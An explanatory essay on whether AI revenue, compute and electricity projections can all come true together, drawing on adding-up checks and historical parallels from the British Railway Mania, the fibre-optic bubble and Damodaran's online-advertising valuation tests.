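# Do AI revenue, compute and adoption projections add up?

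## What does it mean for AI projections to add up?

AI companies, chip makers, electricity utilities and market analysts all publish projections of how artificial intelligence will grow. These projections cover revenue, the data centres that companies plan to build, the chips inside them and the electricity they will draw. Most cover one part of the industry and rest on assumptions about the others, so whether they can all come true together is a separate question, and much of it is arithmetic.

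In October 2026, Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, estimated that the owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover the spending they have announced, pay their financing costs and earn a 12% return on invested capital (yearly after-tax operating profit divided by the capital put in). But Gartner expects at most $3.6 trillion to reach those data centres over the same period, according to *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026). The owners' plans and the revenue forecast therefore don't add up, because the owners cannot build everything they have announced and earn 12% on it by 2030 if they take in only $3.6 trillion.

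This comparison is an adding-up check, which tests whether separate projections can all be true at once, given a total they must share. The total might be the money customers spend on AI, the number of chips factories can make, or the output of the power grid.

### Markets, layers and physical limits

The simplest check is on market share, because companies selling in one market cannot together earn more than customers spend there. Goldman Sachs analysts expect Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to reach about $685 billion in revenue by 2030 (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue*). OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, projects $350 billion for itself in 2030, bringing the total for the two companies to about $1.04 trillion. The consultancy Bain estimates that the AI industry will need about $6 trillion a year by 2031 but expects existing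 AI products to bring in only $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion of that (reported in Dina, 2026, *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*).

So two labs would take roughly 58% to 86% of Bain's total a year early, leaving the rest to Google, Microsoft, Meta and everyone else. That would be difficult but possible, because products that don't exist yet could enlarge the market. Gartner analyst Will Sommer made a similar point about AI providers that hope to sell every layer of the technology themselves: "All of them want to be the full-stack. They can't all be" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *AI infrastructure spending*).

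Another check compares a company's revenue with what it pays its suppliers. OpenAI expects about $840 billion in revenue from 2026 through 2030 and about $856 billion in spending on computing and infrastructure, according to 鲍 (2026), in *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*, which draws on a company presentation obtained by the *Financial Times*. Revenue would therefore fall short of those costs even before salaries. The plan can still work if investors cover the difference, and OpenAI projects a cumulative cash shortfall of $278 billion. Investors will want that money back, so the projections add up only if revenue eventually covers costs and someone is willing to fund the shortfall until then.

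Physical checks compare projections in chips and electricity rather than money. Data centres need accelerators, the chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. They also need electricity, which the industry measures in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. Bain projects nearly 150 GW of new data-centre capacity by 2030. Suppose one accelerator draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. One gigawatt then runs 500,000 accelerators, and 150 GW would run 75 million. If chip factories could make only 50 million in that time, a third of the capacity would go unused, regardless of demand. A chip maker's sales forecast can likewise be converted into the power-station capacity its customers would need.

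### Following one payment

Most mistakes in adding up AI revenue come from losing track of who pays whom. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for an application that reviews contracts. The application company has no model, so it pays an AI lab $50 to use one. The lab pays a cloud company $24 to rent computers. The cloud company buys chips, and $12 of their cost is for this work.

| Company | Receives | Pays the next company | Keeps |
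|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Application company | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| AI lab | $50 | $24 | $26 |
| Cloud company | $24 | $12 | $12 |
| Chip maker | $12 | $0 | $12 |
| Total | $186 | $86 | $100 |

The amounts in the table are invented, but the lab's bill is based on Anthropic's ratio of computing costs to revenue. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), an account of the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering, reports $11.6 billion in revenue and $5.6 billion in computing costs for the second quarter of 2026, or about 48 cents per dollar of revenue. The table leaves out electricity, buildings and the chip maker's suppliers, which would lengthen the chain without changing how it works.

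The $12 needs some explanation, because the cloud company bought its chips before the lawyer opened the contract. Money spent on long-lived assets such as chips and data centres is capital expenditure, or capex. Accountants spread this cost over the asset's expected life, and the amount charged against profit each year is depreciation. A $40,000 chip expected to last five years costs $8,000 a year in the accounts. If newer chips make it worthless after three years, the true cost was over $13,000 a year, and the profits reported in those years were too high.

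The company that spends the capex can also be different from the one whose customers ultimately pay for it. Anthropic spent only $482 million on capex in the first half of 2026, less than a tenth of its computing bill for the second quarter alone, because its suppliers own most of the data centres it uses. Instead, Anthropic has contracts worth $630 billion in total by Tully's count, of which 70% by value are non-cancellable. Suppliers count such contracts in their backlog, which is contracted revenue for services they have not yet delivered. The same contract is thus a future cost in one company's projections and future revenue in another's. If the lab has too few customers, both projections are at risk, so the supplier's forecast is not independent support for the lab's.

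The definition of "revenue" also matters when a company is growing very fast. AI labs often quote run-rate revenue, which scales a recent month or quarter up to a full year. Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies its monthly subscription income by 12, and adds the two, according to a Reuters Breakingviews passage that the software developer Willison (2026) quoted. With $3 billion of usage sales and $500 million of subscriptions, this gives $39 billion plus $6 billion, or $45 billion a year.

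Such a figure measures how fast money is coming in now. It assumes that sales stay exactly where they are, so it isn't really a forecast, and it isn't a record of the past year either. *Anthropic年化营收预计突破千亿美元，OpenAI预计2030年营收达3500亿美元* (金融界, 2026) puts the run rate above $100 billion that Anthropic expected to reach during 2026 next to the $36 billion that OpenAI expected to earn over the whole year. Dividing the first by the second would exaggerate Anthropic's lead, because OpenAI's run rate had also climbed well above its average for the year.

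### Sales, value added and GDP

The four companies in the table report $186 of sales between them, but the law firm paid only $100. The other $86 is the same money counted again as it moves down the chain. If the application company bought the AI lab, the $50 payment between them would become an internal transfer and the total would drop to $136, even though the law firm would still pay $100. Sales should therefore be added up as end-customer revenue, the money that the final users of AI pay, because only that figure stays the same when companies merge, split up or change suppliers.

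Checking whether projections add up is hard because published figures come from every point along the chain. When customers buy access to a model through a cloud platform, OpenAI books only the share it receives from the cloud provider, while Anthropic books the full price (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*) and records the provider's share as a cost (Futurum Group, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). If the provider keeps $20 of a $100 sale, Anthropic reports $100 in revenue where OpenAI would report $80.

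Payments between AI companies also make revenue harder to interpret, for instance when a chip maker invests in a lab that then buys its chips. IDC (2026), a market research firm, argues that the revenue from such arrangements is real but makes reported growth poor evidence of outside demand, and that outsiders can hardly separate it out. Some published totals aren't meant to measure end-customer revenue. In January, Gartner (2026) forecast $2.52 trillion of "AI spending" for the year, including what technology providers spend on their own infrastructure. Comparing that total with the $8.5 trillion that data-centre owners need would mean counting the cost of the data centres as part of the income that pays for them.

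GDP is the sum of value added, and a company's value added is its sales minus what it buys from other companies. The last column of the table shows value added, which totals $100. End-customer revenue, counted once, therefore cannot exceed world GDP, but sales summed over every layer can.

You and Bye, researchers at Epoch AI, compare current growth with the ceiling. They cite an estimate that the generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. If it tripled every year for six years, it would reach about $146 trillion, more than today's world GDP of around $120 trillion. They rightly call the extrapolation very naive, but it shows that either growth slows within about six years or the economy becomes very different.

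AI revenue can rise without raising GDP, however. Suppose the law firm stops paying a paralegal $100 and buys the application instead, while charging its clients the same fees. AI revenue rises by $100. The law firm's value added falls by $100, because it now buys from another company what its own staff used to do. Value added along the AI supply chain rises by $100, so GDP stays the same. GDP rises only if somebody produces more, say because the paralegal finds other work or the firm takes on more clients.

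National accounts also differ from the table by counting chips as investment, so a chip's whole price enters GDP in the year and country in which it is made. A construction boom can therefore raise GDP years before any end customer pays for what the data centres produce.

### Targets and expected values

Companies don't always mean their biggest numbers as forecasts. A "total addressable market", for example, is the yearly revenue a company would have if it captured every possible sale. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’* that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors its market exceeded $30 trillion, and that SpaceX has claimed $28.5 trillion. Two companies can claim the same sales, so adding their markets together can count those sales twice. Anthropic's figure may still be far too high, and one newsletter writer called it absurd,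 given that the GDP of the United States is $32.5 trillion.

Revenue targets are more serious, but a target usually describes what happens if things go well. Suppose three labs each aim for $300 billion a year in a market worth $500 billion. The targets sum to $900 billion, so the labs cannot all meet them. Only one can, because two would need $600 billion.

Now suppose each lab has a 50% chance of hitting its target and otherwise earns nothing. Its expected revenue, the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is $150 billion. The three labs' expected revenues add up to $450 billion, which fits within $500 billion.

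The second calculation works only if $500 billion is the *expected* size of the market, and the market can turn out larger. If the labs succeed or fail independently, there is a one-in-eight chance that all three succeed and earn $900 billion, and a three-in-eight chance that exactly two do and earn $600 billion. Customers therefore have to spend more than $500 billion half the time. If the market can never exceed $500 billion, at most one lab can succeed, so the three chances cannot sum to more than one, and expected revenue from hitting the targets is at most $300 billion. Anyone who defends a set of ambitious targets as "just the upside case" has to say whether their market figure is an expected value or a maximum.

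The defence also doesn't apply to the spending. A lab that hopes for $300 billion in sales has to arrange the computing capacity for it before knowing whether the customers will come. Three such labs may order enough capacity for $900 billion of sales while expecting $450 billion between them. The excess shrinks if the losing labs can cancel their orders. Otherwise, somebody has to pay for capacity that the winners may not want, and most of Anthropic's contracts by value can't be cancelled.

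### What a failed check proves

When projections fail an adding-up check, at least one of them is wrong, or the total they have to fit into is wrong. This is a firm conclusion, but a narrow one. If Goldman's forecast for Anthropic, OpenAI's plan for itself and some estimate of the whole market cannot all be true, the arithmetic gives no reason to doubt OpenAI over Anthropic, or either of them over the market estimate. Picking the culprit takes other evidence. (Passing is weaker still: three projections can fit together perfectly and all be too high.)

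When projections conflict with a total, the total may be the number that is wrong, even though it tends to come from an analyst with nothing to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic once projected a combined $85 billion in revenue for 2027, which The Information, a technology news site, described as optimistic. By August 2026 their combined run rate was already $105 billion, on You and Bye's figures. A sceptic who had treated $85 billion as the most the two companies could earn in 2027 would have correctly seen that any higher forecast conflicted with that limit, but wrongly concluded that the forecast was the error.

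A failed check also doesn't show whether the revenue will never arrive or just arrive late. In *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, the economists Bernstein and Cummings (2026) think that AI is a bubble, and cite several estimates that companies will need $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion a year in additional AI revenue by 2030 to justify their spending. Yet they write, "They may clear that hurdle. Eventually." Gartner doesn't expect data-centre owners to reach the 12% return before the end of 2032. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can probably wait that long, since they have income from other businesses. A smaller cloud company that rents out AI chips and has loans due in 2029 may fail before the revenue arrives.

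## Did adding up the numbers expose the railway and telecoms bubbles?

During the Railway Mania of the 1840s, British investors funded railways whose revenue arrived decades too late. The boom is a good test of whether adding up the numbers can expose a bubble, because many of the necessary figures were in print while people were still deciding what to build. The mathematician Odlyzko (2010) argues in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* that anyone who combined those figures using ordinary arithmetic would have seen that the new lines could not pay.

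A railway company needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, so the mileage Parliament authorised each year is a fair measure of what promoters seriously meant to build. Most of the spending came a year or more after authorisation.

| Year | Miles authorised | Railway investment (£ million) | Investment as share of GDP | Railway revenue (£ million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1844 | 805 | 5.0 | 1.0% | 5.0 |
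| 1845 | 2,700 | 13.1 | 2.4% | 6.1 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 30.0 | 5.2% | 7.5 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 8.4 |
| 1848 | 371 | 33.1 | 5.7% | 9.8 |
| 1850 | 8 | 13.1 | 2.5% | 12.7 |

At the peak in 1847, railway companies spent more than twice as much as Britain spent on its armed forces. Nearly all the money came from private individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters. Nobody at the time could have looked up the percentages in the table, because economic historians worked out the GDP figures much later. The national total that people knew best was tax revenue, about £58 million a year.

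In November 1845 *The Times* published a list of 1,263 proposed railways that would together cost £563 million, slightly more than that year's GDP. Even the railways' keenest supporters agreed that this was absurd, but they replied that many proposals were rivals for the same route and Parliament would pick only one of them. They had a point, because Parliament approved about 8,000 miles and companies had built only about half of that by the early 1850s (Odlyzko 2012, *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*). The total for every proposal therefore proved little, and it made more sense to add up the lines that Parliament had approved, most of which came with a revenue forecast.

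### Counting coaches

The forecasts came from "traffic takers", specialists whom railway promoters hired to give evidence to Parliament. An official of the London and Birmingham Railway devised their method in 1832 for that line's hearings. Observers counted the stage-coaches on the existing road, day and night, for two weeks. The traffic taker allowed ten passengers for a four-horse coach and eight for a two-horse coach, then doubled the total, on the theory that people would travel more once travel was fast and cheap. Most forecasts assumed that each passenger would pay two pence a mile. For freight, the traffic takers counted goods already moving by road in the direction of the line and did not double the total.

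Suppose the observers counted 100 four-horse coaches a week on a 60-mile road. That makes 1,000 passengers, so the forecast for the railway is 2,000. Each pays 120 pence, or half a pound, and the line takes £1,000 a week from passengers.

The assumed doubling was based mainly on one railway. About 450 people a day had travelled between Liverpool and Manchester by coach, and within two years of the line's opening between 1,050 and 1,200 a day were going by train, so a factor of two looked cautious.

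This was a sensible way to forecast traffic for a single line, but it counted the same passengers repeatedly when several companies planned lines through the same district. If a coach passenger could use any of three proposed railways for part of a journey, the traffic taker for each railway would count that passenger and double the count, so the three forecasts together would contain six passengers where the road had one. Parliamentary committees often asked traffic takers whether they had allowed for competing proposals. They usually said no, and neither they nor the committees had a way to correct for the overlap.

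The promoters of the line to Harrogate, in Yorkshire, expected it to be the only one serving the town and forecast revenue of £20,000 a year. Harrogate ended up with three lines, so theirs earned only £10,557. The Brontës had put most of their railway money into the company that owned it, the York and North Midland. A shareholders' committee later calculated that the company's lines authorised before 1845 were earning 7.65% after interest, while those authorised in 1845 were earning 4.15% and those authorised in 1846 were earning 0.07%.

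These cases don't show how much of the national shortfall came from double counting. Odlyzko found no systematic comparison of the Mania's forecasts with results, because mergers had muddled the railways' accounts. The company's later lines also included branches that would probably have done poorly even without competition. Odlyzko infers from the national totals that double counting was the main problem.

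### What the whole network had to earn

A few established railways paid dividends of 10%, and investors came to expect the same from new ones. By August 1846, railways already in service had raised £71 million, lines under construction had authority to raise £51 million, and Parliament had just authorised another £95 million, for a total of £217 million. If running costs took only a third of revenue, which was optimistic, a 10% return required annual revenue equal to 15% of capital, or about £33 million. The £400 million that enthusiasts hoped to see invested by 1850 would have required £60 million a year, which was more than a tenth of GDP and about as much as the government collected in taxes.

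The railways had earned £6.1 million in 1845.

The traffic takers' revenue forecasts were lower than investors hoped, but still far too high. For lines authorised in 1845, they forecast annual revenue of 11.4% of construction cost and a profit of 7%. If the same revenue ratio held for all 8,000 miles authorised from 1844 to 1846, at £20,000 a mile, the new lines would bring in about £18 million a year, and the whole industry's revenue would be at least £24 million. In 1850 it was £12.7 million. Companies had completed only about half the new mileage by then, which explains part of the gap, but revenue from the completed lines was also at least a third below forecast.

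To test whether anyone could have known that the forecasts were too high, Odlyzko applies the traffic takers' method to the entire country at once, so that each coach passenger counts only once. The government taxed coaches by their licensed capacity, and the statistician George Porter had used the licences to calculate that English and Welsh coaches offered 597 million passenger-miles in 1834. Traffic takers usually assumed that coaches ran 60% full, which leaves 358 million. Doubling that and charging two pence a mile gives just under £6 million a year. Adding Scotland would raise the figure, and leaving out the roads that no railway was going to replace would lower it by about as much. Freight, in the same proportion to passengers as in 1845, adds roughly £3 million. The method could therefore support about £9 million of revenue for the whole network, but the forecasts made with it added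 up to at least £24 million.

The £9 million ceiling was a poor forecast. The railways earned £14.4 million in 1851, 60% more, mostly because freight brought in £6.9 million instead of £3 million. The traffic takers had wrongly assumed that traffic would jump when a line opened and then stay level, and Odlyzko's ceiling is based on the same assumption. The check still correctly shows that the investors' hopes were too high. They needed more than three times the ceiling, so an error of this size doesn't change the conclusion.

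The answer depends on the rate of return. Promoters often claimed that railways quadrupled passenger numbers. If they had been right, and passengers had still paid two pence a mile and travelled as far as they did by coach, revenue would have been at most just under £19 million, well short of the £33 million needed for a 10% return. A 5% return on the £246 million that investors had put in by 1850, with running costs at 40% of revenue, required about £20 million. That could have seemed nearly possible to someone who believed passenger numbers would quadruple, but not to someone who trusted only a doubling. On the same assumption about costs, the industry actually earned about 3% in 1850, roughly what a government bond paid.

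### The critics' arithmetic

Several of the Mania's famous and vocal critics did add up the numbers, but the total they used was the supply of capital. *The Times* asked where all the money would come from. James Wilson, the editor of *The Economist*, estimated that Britain generated about £60 million a year for all new investment, while some railway supporters were talking of spending £70 million a year on railways alone. Supporters answered that Britain had spent over £100 million in one year fighting Napoleon, when it was poorer. Some readers even cited Wilson's £60 million as the amount that could safely go into railways.

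Wilson's check was reasonable and had some success. Railway companies spent £44 million in 1847, and by one contemporary estimate they would have spent about £64 million if they had not had such trouble raising capital. But a shortage of capital suggests only that lines will take longer to build, and an investor who heard that warning could conclude that any finished line would be very profitable. Most of the critics thought so too. They considered £20 million to £30 million a year affordable, and spending averaged £33 million from 1846 to 1849, which was enough to ruin shareholders.

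James Morrison, a Member of Parliament and one of the richest men in the world, worried that railways would be too profitable and wanted Parliament to hold down their fares. In an 1846 pamphlet he calculated that £560 million of railway capital earning 5% would yield £28 million a year, enough to pay the interest on the national debt, and he predicted profits on about that scale "in some 20 or 30 years". His forecast proved accurate. Total investment reached £560 million in 1872 and profits reached £28 million in 1875, at a return of between 4% and 5%. But investors were counting on profits of £20 million to £40 million by about 1850, and Morrison never compared his date with theirs.

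Dionysius Lardner, a popular science lecturer, came closest to the right calculation. In the *Edinburgh Review* of October 1846, he noted that existing lines earned about £3,000 a mile in annual revenue, which yielded a profit of only 5%. For 9,000 miles of railway to do equally well, the public would have to spend £27 million a year on rail travel and freight, and the number of passengers would have to rise from 34 million to 153 million. Lardner remarked that the subject opened "many curious and interesting views", but he gave it only about 200 words in a 25,000-word article and never told investors that they would lose money.

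Many people read and reviewed the article, but Odlyzko found only one British editor who appeared to notice the passage, and that editor reprinted it without comment. At least two American writers understood it. Lardner's reputation probably hurt the article's reception. He had publicly doubted that steamships could cross the Atlantic, shortly before one did, and in 1840 he had run away to Paris with another man's wife.

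### The boom that paid

Railway investors also had a good reason to ignore sceptics, who had recently been wrong. An earlier railway boom began in the mid-1830s and absorbed about £70 million by the end of 1843. Relative to the economy, it was about half as large as the Mania, and spending peaked at around 2% of GDP a year. Share prices collapsed after 1836, and construction costs were about twice the estimates. Yet by the mid-1840s the railways it financed were paying more than government bonds, and Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, considers the boom a rare example of a huge speculative mania that succeeded.

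In 1836 the philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill applied something very like an adding-up check to two railways, the Great Western and the London and Southampton. He wrote that "on the face of the matter it seems absurd" to suppose that both could be profitable, though either might be if the other did not exist. By the end of 1843 both were very profitable. Mill was probably thinking of long-distance travellers to the far south-west of England, who could have used either line for part of their journey. His reasoning was sound for them, but they were a small part of the market. Most passengers turned out to be making short trips between places along one line, and the two companies barely competed for those. Local traffic gave companies less protection from competition in the 1840s, because by then they were building lines close together.

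John Ramsay McCulloch, the most prominent British economist of the day, also doubted in 1837 that half the planned railways would pay a decent dividend, at least for a long time. Nearly all of them were paying one by 1843. He was right that the builders' budgets were unrealistic, but the promoters had promised such high returns that a line could cost twice as much as planned and still give investors a respectable profit.

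Good revenue forecasts also helped. For six railways with forecasts from 1836, revenue in 1843 was 80% of the forecast on average, and Odlyzko estimates that growth brought it to within 5% or 10% by 1845. Much of this accuracy was luck. On the line between Edinburgh and Glasgow, there were 50% more passengers in early 1843 than forecast, but they paid 35% less per mile and travelled 20% less far. Together, these errors left passenger revenue about a fifth below the forecast, and further growth closed most of the gap. The forecasts were also supposed to come true within about a year of a line's opening, so judging them by 1845 revenue overstates their accuracy.

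Railway companies advertised their passenger numbers, which were far above forecast, and it became common knowledge that "traffic has exceeded the most sanguine expectations". Investors mistakenly took this to mean that revenue had also exceeded forecasts. They came to treat the traffic takers' figures as a safe minimum, at a time when double counting was making those figures much too high.

The coach-based ceiling of £9 million distinguishes the two railway booms. The lines from the 1830s were earning about £6 million in 1845, which is below the ceiling, while the Mania's investors needed £33 million or more. But nobody could have relied on that ceiling in 1836, when the assumption that railways would double coach traffic was a guess from one 30-mile railway. If the true multiplier had been one or five, the ceiling would have been worthless. By 1845 investors could test it against results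 from about 2,400 miles of railway, evidence that Mill and McCulloch did not have when they judged the first boom.

### Were railway shares overpriced?

Railway share prices doubled between 1843 and 1845, according to *Railway Mania* (2011), a post by a colleague of the economist Gareth Campbell. In *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, Campbell (2012) argues that investors were short-sighted but rational. He says they successfully predicted short-term changes in dividends and priced shares accordingly, but failed to predict what would happen later. His data on 52 established railways, which Odlyzko cites, show dividends rising from 4.3% of invested capital in early 1843 to a peak of 7.3% in July 1847. Investors who bought in the summer of 1845 because they expected dividends to rise were therefore right about dividends for two years.

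Campbell and Turner find in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* that very few investors were naive. Railway insiders invested large sums of their own money and did no better than other experienced investors, so it is unlikely that they had privately added up the numbers and were selling to uninformed investors.

Odlyzko and Campbell agree that investors got the long run wrong, but disagree about whether this was excusable. Odlyzko has the better case against people who were paying for new construction. The return on a line that would open in 1849 depended almost entirely on revenue after 1849, so a good forecast of dividends for the next two years was of little use. Campbell's evidence is more persuasive about people trading shares in lines that were already running. That evidence also means that a high share price is weak evidence that anyone has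 checked whether an industry's total revenue will be large enough, because buyers can predict next year's profits correctly without considering total revenue.

### Doubling every 100 days

A century and a half later, American telecoms companies laid long-distance fibre-optic cable based on a much simpler forecast. In May 2000 Mike O'Dell of WorldCom, whose UUNET subsidiary ran one of the largest internet networks, said in a talk that the internet was doubling every 100 days. John Sidgmore, also of WorldCom, had been giving similar talks for years.

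Doubling every 100 days amounts to growing about 12.5-fold a year (2 to the power of 3.65). O'Dell predicted growth of between one million and ten million times over the next five years. Even if the number of internet users had grown twentyfold in that time, each would have needed to send and receive 50,000 times as much data to reach the lower figure. Somebody who kept a 56-kilobit dial-up modem busy in 2000 would have had to keep a 2.8-gigabit connection just as busy by 2005.

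The industry's claims also contradicted each other. Odlyzko (2008) points out in *Technology manias* that Global Crossing, another builder of fibre networks, was claiming twofold growth a year while WorldCom claimed tenfold. Over five years, that is 32-fold growth compared with 100,000-fold. One company can outgrow its market for a while, but not by this much. If WorldCom had carried a tenth of all traffic and grown tenfold a year while the total only doubled, it would have carried half the traffic after one year and two and a half times the total after two. The two claims could not both describe the internet as a whole, but this doesn't show whether the builders' planned market shares added up to more than 100%.

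The growth rate mattered so much because companies have to lay cable before the traffic arrives. If traffic grows 12.5-fold a year, a network with room for 100 times its current traffic fills up in less than two years, so its owner should already be laying more cable. If traffic only doubles each year, the same network has enough room for more than six and a half years. A company that believed WorldCom would therefore expect a shortage, while one that believed Global Crossing would see a glut.

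American companies spent about $100 billion on long-haul fibre that Odlyzko considers a waste, apart from some indirect benefits. He argues that leading people on Wall Street and in Silicon Valley believed the WorldCom talks, so the claim plausibly encouraged the building. It is harder to say how much of the fibre was built because of it. WorldCom itself was telling some audiences that its heavy capital spending was over while telling others that it would grow tenfold a year.

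General pessimism about the internet would not have been a good guide either. In 2000, many people also wrongly believed that online search and advertising had no business case.

### Time to stop

Lardner's article appeared after Parliament had authorised most of the Mania's mileage, but before investors had paid for most of it. Railway companies spent more than £100 million from 1847 to 1849. Shareholders had usually paid a small deposit and owed the rest in instalments whenever the company asked, so they could not just walk away. They could vote to abandon a line, though, and about half the authorised mileage went unbuilt. Where construction was well under way, finishing a line that would earn a little often looked better than abandoning it. That is partly why spending kept rising for two years after share prices peaked in the summer of 1845.

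Parliament stopped looking at the forecasts. It had so many railway bills to consider in 1846 that a House of Commons committee recommended dropping the compulsory report on traffic and profits, which it thought took up time "with little public benefit". By the following year, traffic takers had all but disappeared from the hearings. Their evidence covered single lines, so it would not have exposed the double counting by itself, but someone could have added the forecasts together.

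Newspapers don't seem to have made much difference. Campbell, Turner and Walker, in *The Role of the Media in a Bubble*, find no evidence that press sentiment made the Mania worse or ended it. Knowing about past bubbles didn't help much either. Charles Mackay, whose *Extraordinary Popular Delusions and the Madness of Crowds* is still the most famous book on the subject, was editing a Glasgow newspaper at the time and was one of the Mania's most enthusiastic supporters. Wilson's warnings may have "saved several men their fortunes", as he liked to recall. But in November 1845 he also advised shareholders in established railways to keep their shares, and by the end of 1849 railway shares had fallen about 60% from their peak.

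Railway insiders could see by 1848 that demand was too low, and telecoms insiders could see the same by 2001. Odlyzko says creative accounting delayed the financial collapse by another year in both cases.

Selling early was also risky. In January 1840, the market valued a group of unfinished or newly opened British railways at 20% less than investors had put into them. Shares in the London and Southampton (renamed the London and South Western by 1840) were often worth less in the late 1830s than investors had paid in. But by the end of 1843, an investor who had kept paying the instalments and taken up every new share on offer had put in £95.50 for each original share and owned shares worth £172. The Mania's investors needed far more patience. Railways in Britain and Ireland earned £109.4 million in 1905, well above the £60 million that the enthusiasts of 1845 had expected for about 1850.

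## Can companies' valuations imply more revenue than their market holds?

The price of a fast-growing technology company depends on profits that investors expect many years away, and those profits require revenue. An analyst can therefore work backwards from a company's current valuation to the revenue it will need in ten years to justify it, then add up these revenues for every company in the same market. If the total is larger than the market could plausibly become, the companies are probably overpriced as a group, even if each price looks sensible on its own.

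In *When the pieces add up to too much*, the finance professor Aswath Damodaran (2013) did this for online advertising, looking ahead to 2023. We can now check whether he was right.

### From a price to a revenue figure

Damodaran started with enterprise value, which is the market value of a company's shares plus its debt minus its cash. For Google on October 14, 2013, this was $291.6 billion plus $5.0 billion minus $56.0 billion, or $240.6 billion. He then assumed that investors wanted a 10% annual return (the cost of capital) and that Google would keep 22.49% of its revenue as operating profit, as it had over the previous twelve months. He also assumed that each dollar Google reinvested would add $1.50 to its annual revenue.

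The remaining unknown is how fast revenue has to grow. For any growth rate, an analyst can project ten years of revenue, calculate the profit, subtract tax and reinvestment, and discount the remaining cash by 10% a year, so that $2.59 in 2023 counts as $1 in 2013. The analyst then adds a value for all later years. If the total is below $240.6 billion, the growth rate is too low to justify the price, and the analyst tries a higher one.

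To justify its market value, Google needed its revenue to rise from $56.6 billion to $168.3 billion, or about 11.5% a year. The higher figure is its implied revenue, which is a requirement rather than a forecast. Anyone who accepted the other assumptions but expected less revenue should have concluded that the shares were too expensive.

### The 2013 test

Damodaran repeated the calculation for the other listed companies that sold online advertising, assuming a 25% margin for most of them. He counted only the part of each company's implied revenue that would come from advertising, which totaled $319.2 billion for 2023.

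He estimated the size of the market using a scenario he considered optimistic. All advertising would grow by 4% a year, and the online share would rise from 19.83% to 40%, continuing its pace of the previous two years. That gave $303 billion. The companies needed 5% more than this, not counting private companies such as Snapchat and Pinterest. He concluded that they were collectively overvalued, though one or two would win, with Google and Facebook the early leaders.

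Readers found mistakes in Damodaran's total. One pointed out that most of Yahoo's value came from its stakes in Alibaba and Yahoo Japan, and that LinkedIn earned far less of its revenue from advertising than he had assumed. He accepted both points, which lower the total. Another noted that he had left out Amazon and Apple, which would raise it. Because the gap was only 5%, corrections like these could have reversed the result.

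A third reader called the $303 billion figure much too pessimistic because so many people in India and elsewhere were coming online. Damodaran replied that advertising depends on companies' budgets, which don't grow just because there are more people to advertise to.

The reader was right about the number. Worldwide digital advertising revenue was $635.3 billion in 2023, according to GroupM's *2024 Global Midyear Forecast* (2024). That figure excludes traditional media's websites and streaming services. It includes $127 billion of advertising sold by retailers and delivery companies, a category that was tiny in 2013, but the remaining $508 billion is far above Damodaran's estimate.

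Alphabet (2024), Google's parent company, reported revenue of $307.4 billion for 2023. That was 83% more than the implied figure and slightly more than Damodaran had allowed for the entire online advertising market. Advertising made up about three-quarters of Alphabet's revenue in the last three months of 2023. If that share held for the whole year, Alphabet alone sold over 70% of the advertising that all the companies on the list had needed between them. Its operating profit was $84.3 billion, compared with about $38 billion in Damodaran's calculation.

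He made the same mistake again in 2015, as the figures in *The Market is Huge! Revisiting the Big Market Delusion* (Damodaran, 2019) show. The table compares his calculations with GroupM's data, which for 2025 and 2029 are forecasts made in 2024.

| Year of test | Target year | Implied revenue ($ billion) | Damodaran's estimate of the market ($ billion) | Digital advertising in target year ($ billion) | First year it exceeded implied revenue |
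|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2013 | 2023 | 319 | 303 | 635 | 2019 |
| 2015 | 2025 | 523 | 466 | 758 (forecast) | 2022 |
| 2019 | 2029 | 573 | none given | 986 (forecast) | 2023 |

In 2019 Damodaran noticed that implied revenue had barely risen since 2015, although the target year had moved four years later. He took this as a sign that investors were starting to accept the market's limits, and suggested that a correction might be happening slowly. Digital advertising passed the 2019 figure six years before its target year.

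### Why the ceiling was too low

Damodaran's scenario put all advertising at about $758 billion in 2023, with $455 billion of it offline. On GroupM's figures, the total was $918 billion and only $283 billion of that was outside the digital category. His estimate for online advertising was therefore $332 billion too low. A little over half of this error came from overestimating offline advertising, and the rest came from underestimating how much companies would spend on advertising altogether. (GroupM may not define its categories exactly as Damodaran's source did, so the split is approximate.)

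From 2019 to 2023, digital advertising grew by $310 billion while all other advertising shrank by only $12 billion. By then, nearly all the growth was new spending, so limited budgets were a poor reason to expect online advertising to stall.

The coach-based ceiling for Britain's railways was also too low, but investors needed more than three times that much revenue, so the error didn't matter. The companies Damodaran examined needed only 1.05 times his ceiling, so he could be right only if his guess about advertising ten years later was almost exact. With a ceiling that uncertain, a 5% excess is hardly evidence that the companies needed more revenue than the market would hold.

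Tony Wible, an analyst at the investment bank Janney Montgomery Scott, made a similar calculation over a much shorter period. In MediaVillage's *Wible's Weekly*, he estimated that a single company capturing all the internet advertising sold in 2015 would be worth $542 billion, based on the average ratio of price to sales growth among twelve large internet companies. Those twelve companies were worth $724 billion, or 33% more, although they had only about 80% of the market. Using Google's slightly higher ratio and assuming faster industry growth raised the estimate to $665 billion, which removed most of the excess.

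Wible acknowledged that investors were looking well beyond 2015, and he didn't predict an imminent fall in prices. But their longer horizon is a serious problem for his comparison, because the internet advertising market in 2023 was nearly five times as large as the $132 billion or so he expected for 2015.

### The big market delusion

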